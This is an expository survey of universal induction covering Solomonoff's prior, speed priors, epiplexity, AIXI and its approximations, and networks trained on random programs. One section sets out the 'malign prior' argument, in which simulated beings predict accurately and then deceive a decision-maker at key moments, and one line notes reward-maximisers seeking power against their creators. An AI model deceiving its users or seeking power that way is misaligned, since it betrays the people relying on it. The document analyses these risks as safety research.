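Some learning is still possible when the data come from a process that contains a cipher. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees a stream of items and has to label each one, for example as above or below some unknown threshold. The items may come from any process that a program can imitate within a given polynomial time, including one with a cipher inside it. They prove that a single algorithm can handle all these processes, with a rate of mistakes that shrinks towards zero. The labels must follow a fixed rule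 from a fairly simple family, and the algorithm needs a subroutine that finds rules in the family that fit the data. Voitovych and colleagues compare their algorithm to Levin's search because it does nearly as well as if it had known the process in advance, with an overhead that depends on how short and fast the program for the process is. It can succeed even if the items remain as unpredictable as coin tosses, because it only has to predict the labels.

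### Penalising slow programs

An obvious repair to Solomonoff's theory is to include running time in the prior, as Schmidhuber did in 2002 with his speed prior. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains it with a monkey at a keyboard that has to type a time limit and then a program. If the program doesn't finish within the limit, it prints nothing.

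Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this assigns a weight of about 2^(−2L)/t to an L-bit program that runs for t steps. They propose a variant with the weight 2^(−L)/t, in which doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

The dominance argument still works. Against a 100-bit program that takes a million steps, the variant's regret is at most 100 + log₂ 1,000,000, or about 120 bits. This limit rises slowly as the program keeps running. If printing n digits takes n² steps, going from a thousand digits to a million adds about 20 bits. Filan and colleagues prove that, for both priors, the number of errors on any sequence a program can print in polynomial time grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For sequences with some randomness, they could prove a good bound only for their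 variant.

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, but they are far from practical. Filan and colleagues' methods for approximating them take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. No method can approximate them in polynomial time for every sequence, because Putnam's construction would then yield a polynomial-time sequence on which the predictor gets every digit wrong, even though it must learn all such sequences.

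A speed prior does not help with the cipher either, because it penalizes only running time, and the cipher's program is fast as well as short. The difficulty is in finding the program. If a program can print a sequence in polynomial time, predicting that sequence with Schmidhuber's prior also takes only polynomial time. But the calculation includes a constant factor of 2^(2L), where L is the program's length in bits, and the key alone contributes 2⁵¹² to that factor.

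The penalty may also fall on the wrong hypotheses. Quantum mechanics has short equations, but physicists know of no general way to simulate it on an ordinary computer without the work growing exponentially. An exact description of 300 interacting particles with two states each takes about 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists accept the theory because its predictions are accurate, and the difficulty of simulating it hardly seems to count against its truth. It is hard to see why a prior meant to express good judgement about the laws of nature should favour laws that our computers can simulate quickly.

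How much the running-time penalty matters depends on how the running time grows. A theory that needs 2³⁰⁰ steps for each experiment starts with a 300-bit penalty. Repeating the experiment a thousand times adds only about ten bits, so a theory that predicts well can make up for it. But if the running time doubles with every new digit, the penalty grows by one bit per digit, and even a perfectly accurate theory gains almost nothing over a program that treats the digits as coin tosses.

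### What a learner with limited time can extract

Finzi and colleagues limit the learner's computation time rather than changing the prior. They apply MDL only to models that can calculate probabilities and generate samples within a time limit T. They call the length of the best such model the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the expected length of the data when encoded using that model the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract within that time, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to it.

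An endless repetition of 01 has little entropy and little epiplexity. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model gives every digit a probability of one half. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure random-number generator looks almost the same as coin tosses on both measures. The expected length is an average over all possible keys, so building one key into the model doesn't help, and a model that worked out the key from the data would exceed the time limit. Simply adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity would not give this result, because each particular output has a short, fast program that prints it.

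They also tried the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The team trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly throughout training on rule 54, which had the highest estimated epiplexity.

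The programs for these three rules are equally long and equally fast, so neither program length nor running time predicts which ones the networks can learn. This counts against the simplest version of the descriptive claim, that networks learn whatever has a short program. Still, anyone who suspected a cellular automaton could find rule 30 almost instantly by testing all 256 rules, since simulating one for 48 steps takes only about 3,000 cell updates. The estimates depend on the type of network and how gradient descent trains it, as well as on the amount of computation.

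In another experiment, the team ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells but hid some of the starting cells. The networks could still learn to predict as well as the missing information allowed, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Levin's search has the same kind of exponential growth, and it is what would happen if the networks were trying every possible combination of hidden cells.

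The order of the data matters too. A person who sees two large prime numbers can easily predict their product, but predicting the primes from the product is hard, even though Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same in both directions. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but the networks learned more structure and were later better at judging which side was ahead.

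A learner with little time may need a longer program than the one that produced the data, in which case a strict preference for short programs would be a handicap. On rule 54, the team compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out the rows in between. With a small budget, the direct networks did better. They apparently learned about patterns that travel along the row and collide, and their estimated epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, probably by learning the simple rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Achille and Soatto similarly argue that an animal that has to react quickly may do better by memorising how feathers and stones fall than by calculating from a general law.

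Measurements of epiplexity are rough. Finzi and colleagues use two methods. The easier one adds up how far a network's loss during training exceeds its final loss. They describe it as a heuristic, and it usually gives figures several times higher than their more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long. The two mostly agree on which data have more structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and that a network could be trained to increase directly. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that what a network learns will be useful for any particular task.

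With these methods, Finzi and colleagues found the most structure in ordinary text, less in chess games and least in small images, where over 99 per cent of the information was random. In principle, a much shorter program might generate all these data by simulating the physics of the world that produced them. They think this would probably take more computation than any physical observer could perform, so in practice a learner has to treat such data as complex.

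## AIXI, the agent built on the universal prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose actions. Its actions affect what comes next, whereas a predictor only has to forecast it. Like the mixture, AIXI is incomputable. It also exposes weaknesses in the universal prior that don't show up in prediction.

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards.

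### How AIXI chooses an action

If the agent's life ends at cycle m, its action at cycle t is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−|q|).

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and the round brackets contain whatever each operation ranges over.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when a universal machine runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ. These observations and rewards are the real past followed by one imagined future. The sum therefore excludes programs that don't reproduce the past, and the remaining programs give the weight of that future. The square brackets contain the reward that future would bring. Each earlier Σ sums over what might follow an action, and each max picks the best action at that point, given everything the agent would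 have seen by then. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons each cycle, and only two programs still fit the past. The first program is three bits long, and in it the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button gives nothing. The second is five bits long, and in it the left button gives 0.5 and the right button gives 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. With one cycle left, AIXI presses the left button, because its expected reward is 0.5 and the right button's is 0.2. With ten cycles left, pressing left every time earns 5, but pressing right once reveals which program is true. If it is the first, AIXI gets nothing for that press and then presses left nine times, for a total of 4.5. If it is the second, AIXI keeps pressing right and earns 10. The expected total is 5.6, so AIXI tries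 the right button. It does so whenever five or more cycles remain, although the formula has no separate term that rewards exploration.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average across environments weighted by the universal prior, though some can earn more in particular environments. This follows almost directly from AIXI's definition, so it is persuasive only to someone who already accepts the prior. The mixture's bound on prediction errors also carries over to AIXI, but it covers only the results of actions the agent actually takes.

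### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ingredients to define a scale on which any agent has a score. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The rewards stand in for goals. An environment that plays chess, for example, would pay the agent for winning.

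Summing over all environments is meant to capture breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. An agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher, since it can exploit some regularity almost anywhere. Remembering further back raises the score, because some simple environments reward an agent for alternating between two actions. Planning ahead also raises it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times as large.

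Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity so that their measure rewards good judgement, even when a sensible bet goes wrong. For them, good judgement includes preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In their example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing it over only if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes without hesitating, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. But the first player does better on average over all environments, weighted by simplicity.

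*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting environments by simplicity does have odd effects. If an environment that plays chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play in it adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score. The score therefore depends mostly on very simple environments, and which ones are simple depends on the choice of universal machine.

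AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, but this is not independent evidence for AIXI, because they derived the measure from its equations. The measure is incomputable, though a program can approximate it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test from it and found that this was not straightforward.

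The measure also counts against the claim that intelligence just is search over programs, because it considers only what an agent achieves. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could look up AIXI's first k actions in a table with one entry for each possible history. If rewards after that point count for little, this agent would score almost as high as AIXI without searching. But with ten possible percepts per cycle, a table covering twenty cycles would need more than 10¹⁹ entries, all filled in beforehand.

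### A version that runs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. They replaced both halves of AIXI's formula, the mixture over programs and the exhaustive planning.

The agent's hypotheses are prediction suffix trees rather than programs, and each tree predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent ones. For example, one tree has three estimates of the probability that the next bit is a 1. It uses the first if the last bit was a 1, and otherwise looks one bit further back to choose between the other two. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context (the recent bits that select an estimate), the estimate is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so after three ones and no zeros it is 87.5 per cent.

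Smaller trees get more weight. If trees may look back at most three bits, the one above takes five bits to describe and has weight 1/32. In most of the experiments, the trees could look back 64 or 96 bits, which allows far too many trees to list. But context tree weighting calculates the exact average over all of them, and the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to how far back the trees may look.

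Exhaustive planning is just as impractical. In a maze with four actions and sixteen possible observations, looking eight cycles ahead means considering 64⁸ futures, or about 280 trillion, without even counting the different rewards. The agent instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Each simulated future starts at the root of a search tree and follows actions that have done well so far or that the agent has rarely tried. When it leaves the known part of the tree, it adds a node and continues with random actions. The agent then updates the average reward of every node along the way. Given enough simulations, these averages converge on the values that exhaustive planning would give for the same model.

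The agent started each game without knowing the rules. Veness and colleagues let it learn while taking many random actions, then switched the random actions off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and thinking time it needed to play nearly optimally. The last column gives the reward when a simpler planner replaced the tree search. This planner tries each possible next action and follows it with random ones.

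| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
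| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and one point each time it listens, and listening gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner did little better in this version than an agent that listens forever. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the agent's score matched the best possible average against a perfect opponent, 1/18 of a chip per round. The agent also did at least as well as two rival learning methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them.

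The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could observe only the walls next to it and rough clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

These results are good evidence for combining a mixture with planning, but only weak evidence for the universal prior. A short program can generate a reward on every prime-numbered cycle, but no tree with a 96-bit memory can predict that pattern. Veness and colleagues say that the agent could not cope with real images or sound. They also had to add random exploration by hand, because planning far enough ahead to see the value of information took too much computation. The simpler planner's good results suggest that most of these games depended more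 on learning an accurate model than on planning.

Much of the later work is theoretical. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIQI, an agent that predicts its total reward over the next H cycles rather than its observations. It divides that total into a fixed number of levels and learns which level will follow each action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals, partly because an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computation that brute-force approximations need grows very rapidly with each equal step up Legg and Hutter's scale.

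### When the prior expects ruin

The choice of universal machine matters much more to AIXI than to a predictor, because an agent can avoid the evidence that would correct it.

The two buttons illustrate this. Suppose that on another machine, a one-bit program gives a reward of 0.5 for the left button but stops all reward forever once the agent presses the right one. The two earlier programs each become one bit longer, and the weights are in the ratio 32 : 4 : 1. With ten cycles left, trying the right button has an expected total reward of 28/37, or about 0.76, compared with 5 for always pressing left. The right button is never worth trying, however long the agent's life. Pressing left can't change the weights, since all three programs give 0.5 for it. If the right button in fact gives 1, AIXI will never find this out and will receive half the reward it could have.

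Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen with any computable policy, that is, any rule of behaviour a program can follow. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent obeys the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They give this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, and the combination is still a universal prior.

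While the agent obeys, the two parts make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at 1 : ε. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the expected reward for deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, AIXI obeys the policy as long as it expects more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward for doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because fear of hell can keep the agent committed to any ideology.

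This prior would do little harm to a predictor. As long as the agent obeys the policy, the prior gives every history slightly more than half the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it, so the predictor's regret is less than one bit. The agent, however, can lose almost as much reward as the scale allows. For example, if the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns a point for each, a dogmatic AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. Some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's scale when it is defined with an ordinary machine, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum under another choice of machine.

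Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as the policy in every environment. The proof requires only that the class of environments is large enough to contain environments like this one.

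Leike and Hutter don't show that AIXI would behave like this on an ordinary machine. But nobody has proved that it wouldn't, and AIXI has no invariance theorem to limit how much the choice of machine affects its behavior.

Adding exploration is a partial remedy. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, explores enough that its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, regardless of the choice of machine. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because its behaviour counts as optimal once nothing it does makes any difference. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be. The normative claim is therefore much weaker for action than for prediction.

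### An agent outside its own world

In AIXI's formula, each program receives the actions as input from outside. No hypothesis describes the machinery that chooses them, so AIXI can represent damage to that machinery only as a change in its observations and rewards. AIXI is also incomputable, so no computable environment contains another AIXI, and two AIXIs that meet are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

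*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with universes, which contain the agent as well as everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so its actions can be evidence about the rest of the universe.

This matters most when agents resemble each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two agents that treat each other's choices as fixed both defect and get 1.

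Suppose the two players are copies of the same program. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's. If it assigns probability p to the copy matching its choice, it expects a payoff of 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, and for exact copies p is 1.

The universal prior favors this kind of reasoning. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, the description of a universe with two copies of the agent needs to include the program only once, while describing a universe with two unrelated agents whose programs are that long takes about 1,000 bits more. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its surroundings.

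The hypotheses must also include the true universe, including the agents in it. This can be done with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own output in order to output the opposite, the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. With this oracle, the agents can predict one another consistently and reach an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes, so the oracle alone does not remove the problem of dogmatic priors.

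Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether cooperating with a copy is rational. Causal decision theorists hold that only the effects of a choice should count, and one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theorists, who hold that one should choose the action that it would be the best news to learn one had chosen. The embedded agent is no easier to build than AIXI, because no computer can supply the oracle it needs.

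*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) argues that AIXI depends on the universal machine because it separates mind from world and uses the machine to interpret between them. Bennett's alternative describes the agent and its surroundings in one finite vocabulary. It prefers the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that would complete the widest range of tasks, over the shortest. This preference is computable, and in his experiments it generalised substantially better than choosing the shortest description.

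### Is the universal prior malign?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some of the short programs in Solomonoff's mixture contain intelligent beings who would try to manipulate anyone using it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in full.

The prior ignores running time, so a short program can simulate a universe. Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, has rules that fit in a few bytes. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading the output might take 16 bytes in total, and suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

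The instruction for reading the output might be to record the state of a certain cell at regular intervals. Beings in such a universe could work out its laws and realise that their universe is one of the programs in the mixture. They could guess which cells are simplest to specify and take control of them. If they wanted influence in other universes, they could look for a civilisation that was about to base an important decision on the universal prior, simulate it, and output exactly what that civilisation had observed so far. These accurate predictions would give their program weight in the mixture, and they would change the output when the decision was made.

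A program that predicts well and then deceives needs no extra bits to encode the deception. It contains only the physics of the beings' universe, and their plan to deceive arises from running it.

The honest program is also long, because it has to specify our universe and then pick out one stream of data in it, such as the readings of a particular instrument on a particular planet. The beings can save bits because they care only about places where somebody is using the prior. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to a billion uses a universal machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these cases would make their program a billion to a trillion times as likely in them, a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

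Solomonoff's guarantee does not exclude this. If the correct program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's total loss can be up to 1,000 bits greater than that program's. The mixture could therefore give the true outcome a probability of only one in a thousand on about 100 occasions, which the beings would choose for their importance.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an initial scepticism: if simulators like these are a likely explanation of someone's observations, then taking them seriously is good reasoning. Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, has no concept of its own place in the world. It doesn't assume that it runs on a computer, and as far as it can tell, its data could just as well have come from the inside of a star. It therefore treats it as a coincidence that the data come from a decision-maker's instruments,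 and the simulators' interest in decision-makers would explain that coincidence. People already know that anything that reasons about the world must be somewhere in it, so they have no such coincidence to explain. On this account, the argument depends on whether the physics of the simulators' universe takes more bits to describe than our location in ours.

Nobody can calculate either number, and an error of 20 bits would change the odds by a factor of about a million. Wyeth still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference.

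Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that a single simple universe might dominate, and that even if a hundred universes were equally powerful, the beings in each could interfere with a probability of 1 per cent, so that each group would sometimes succeed.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) discusses a different doubt, about computing power. The beings need to understand someone else's use of the prior well enough to control it, and they must do this with much less computation than using the prior takes. One reply there is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

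It is also unclear how much the argument depends on the Solomonoff prior. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, thinks it applies to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are only about its own observations and actions. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) also argues that the Solomonoff prior is not essential. If this is right, a speed prior is not a reliable defence, although it would penalise programs that have to simulate whole civilisations before predicting anything. Xu also suggests using precise historical data to choose the universal machine. The beings would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out which version of the prior they were trying to influence.

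## Networks trained to predict the output of random programs

Veness and colleagues made AIXI practical by restricting its hypotheses to a class that a computer can average over exactly. Another approach keeps programs as the hypotheses but only approximates the average. Researchers run random programs on a universal machine and train a neural network to predict their output. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can predict a new sequence quickly.

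### Why log loss leads to a mixture

The machine with three programs from the worked example shows why such training might produce something like Solomonoff's predictor. If someone feeds it random bits many times and records the output, about 35 of every 512 runs will print 010101. The next digit is a 0 in 33 of these runs and a 1 in the other two.

If a network trained on these sequences assigns a probability of 33/35 to a 0 after 010101, its average loss is 0.32 bits. The loss would be 0.39 bits at a probability of 99 per cent and 1 bit at 50 per cent. Average loss is always lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, which here is 33/35, the same as the mixture's prediction. Training therefore pushes the network towards the mixture's predictions, even though the network is trained only on the digits and isn't given the programs, their weights or Bayes' rule.

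The same reasoning works for any collection of sources, as Ortega and colleagues explained in 2019. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues applied it to a universal machine in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They replaced Solomonoff's prior with a bounded version that a computer can sample, in which programs have at most L bits and stop after s steps or n symbols of output. As these limits rise, the bounded prior approaches M from below. Some programs stop printing early, but a network's probabilities always add up to one, so the team counted the loss only on symbols that a program had printed. The training target is then a rescaled version of Solomonoff's prior.

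A real network may never reach this target, because it would need unlimited samples, enough capacity to represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about capacity and training unrealistic and concede that convergence follows from them almost by definition.

### Sixty-four million random programs

Grau-Moya's team at Google DeepMind ran the first experiment of this kind. Their machine, BrainPhoque, is a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language from 1993. It has seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a row of 200 cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two mark the start and end of a loop, and one prints the number. Each cell holds one of 17 values. The computer picks each instruction at random when the program first reaches it, so each extra instruction makes a program seven times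 less likely. A run ends after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols, so no program has more than 1,000 instructions.

The team tested five network designs in three sizes each: transformers, plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, and recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape added for storing symbols. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward, and LSTMs are recurrent networks with better memory. The largest transformer had six layers and the largest recurrent networks had three. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

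The team could compare the networks with the exact mixture on one kind of data, sequences from random prediction trees up to 24 levels deep. Context tree weighting, the method in Veness's agent, calculates the ideal predictions for these sequences. After training on such sequences, the largest transformer matched the ideal predictor's total loss on 6,000 new ones, and the largest LSTM came close. This is the experiment's best evidence that a network can learn to behave like a mixture. But it is weak evidence about complicated sources, because half of all trees drawn this way have no branches, which makes them biased coins, and contexts of eleven or more bits were rare.

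Other networks were trained on fifteen algorithmic tasks at once, including reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. Larger networks did better on these tasks too, and the largest transformer did best.

Nobody can calculate the ideal loss, that of Solomonoff's predictor, for random programs, so the team used an upper bound on it. The bound was the length in bits of the program that printed each sequence, after deleting instructions that obviously had no effect. All the networks had a lower average loss than this bound, without access to the programs. But the bound is loose, because a shorter program may print the same sequence and Solomonoff's predictor sums over all the programs that print it. Only about one program in 5,000 printed anything irregular, so much of the task was continuing simple repetition. The networks had higher loss on sequences from longer programs, but almost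 any account of learning would predict that.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* objects to this type of evidence because any good general-purpose predictor will exploit visible regularities, whether or not it weights programs by their length. So a low loss is compatible with Solomonoff induction but does not show that the network is performing it. The objection is weaker against the tree experiment, which used the mixture itself for comparison, than against the experiment with random programs.

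The team also tested the networks trained on random programs, without further training, on the other two kinds of data. The transformers gained a little accuracy on the fifteen tasks, and the LSTMs did best on the tree sequences.

The networks generalized poorly to sequences longer than those in training. On test sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions collapsed soon after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times those of the other architectures. The LSTMs were the most accurate. Solomonoff's mixture does not have this problem, because its total error on any computable source is bounded however long the sequence is.

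### How much damage a small error can do

A trained network is at best close to the mixture, so its guarantee may be weaker. Li and Teng prove a theorem about any predictor whose average log loss is at most η bits above the exact mixture's. The average is over all sources, in proportion to their weights in training, and the η bits have to cover the entire sequence, even an infinite one. On a source with a positive weight w, the predictor's expected total squared error is then at most about

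1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The exact mixture's limit is 0.69 × log₂(1/w), so the second term comes from the predictor's imperfect approximation of the mixture. This term is why squared errors could add up to thousands on the one-in-a-million source described earlier. Because the limit is finite, the predictor still converges on the truth for every source in the mixture, but it may take a very long time.

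The division by w comes from averaging. If a source makes up a thousandth of the training data, losing an extra thousand bits on it raises the average loss by only one bit. Li and Teng show that predictors this bad exist. They pick an opening string to which the mixture gives a small probability q, then alter the mixture so that it guesses fifty-fifty for the next η/q digits after that opening. Few sequences begin this way, so the average loss rises by at most η. But on a source that always begins this way, the altered predictor ignores the evidence for η/q digits. Under the universal prior, each extra bit of program length doubles the potential extra error but adds only 0.69 to the exact mixture's limit. Averaged over all the training sources, however, the extra error is at most 0.69η.

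The condition on η is hard to meet. If a network loses an extra thousandth of a bit on every digit forever, its total excess is infinite and the theorem no longer applies to the infinite sequence. The same argument does work for a fixed length, such as the 256 symbols in Grau-Moya's training data, but it doesn't cover longer sequences, where the transformers failed. Li and Teng leave that case as an open problem. For random programs, nobody can measure η, because that would require the exact mixture's loss. Li and Teng trained no networks to test their results.

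An imperfect predictor is also more sensitive to the choice of universal machine. With ten-bit translators, an exact predictor loses at most about ten extra bits. Li and Teng's bound on an imperfect predictor's average error, however, also includes η times a factor of up to 4¹⁰ (about a million).

If trainers devote a tenth of the data to a neglected family of tasks, the average guarantee for that family depends on that tenth, however rare the family was before. This is a reason to mix the output of random programs with data from tasks that people care about. Trainers could also square each sequence's loss before averaging, which penalises rare large losses more heavily. The bound on the extra loss from imperfect training then grows only with the square root of 1/w, where w is the family's share of the training data, but it gains a term that rises slowly with the length of the sequence.

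### A network that writes the programs

Most random programs produce uninteresting output, so Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to programs with interesting output and sampled new programs from it. The share with interesting output rose from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent, but the team had not yet retrained its networks on the new programs. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passes random noise through a random machine, feeds the output to another, and repeats. Under carefully controlled conditions, each pass brings the data closer to the universal prior, though the process isn't guaranteed to reach it.

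In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues instead train a second network, the generator, to write the programs. Both the generator and the learner are transformers that start with random parameters. The generator writes in a language like BrainPhoque, with ten extra instructions for common operations and one that reads random bytes. The learner trains to predict each program's output one byte at a time, and the generator gets a reward for each program.

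Cowsik and colleagues base a program's reward on how training on its output would change the learner's parameters. They compare this change with how the parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far. A program gets a high reward if its output would cause a large change along the same line. Output that the learner has already learned to predict would change the parameters little, and noise should push them in unrelated directions. Rewarding programs only for being hard to predict would favour random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. A penalty keeps the generator close to a fixed prior in which each extra instruction makes a program nineteen times less likely. The training pool also includes old programs and slightly altered versions of successful ones.

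The team then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on. The table gives the loss in bits per byte for networks with a million parameters. A network that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would have a loss of 8. In the first column of results, the programs come from the fixed prior. In the second, the generator trains as usual, but with the rewards shuffled randomly among the programs.

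| Data | Fixed prior | Shuffled rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Speech recordings | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The DNA data use only eight symbols, so a predictor that knew nothing else would lose 3 bits per symbol. With the fixed prior, the learner did no better than that on DNA, and it had learned almost nothing about text or code.

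Shuffling the rewards preserves about three quarters of the improvement on text, but little more than a third on photographs. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on identifying which programs are useful. That part may come from the pool of altered programs, which the team spreads across different lengths and loop depths. The reward still matters, because reversing its sign gave a loss of 10.62 bits on text, worse than treating all bytes as equally likely.

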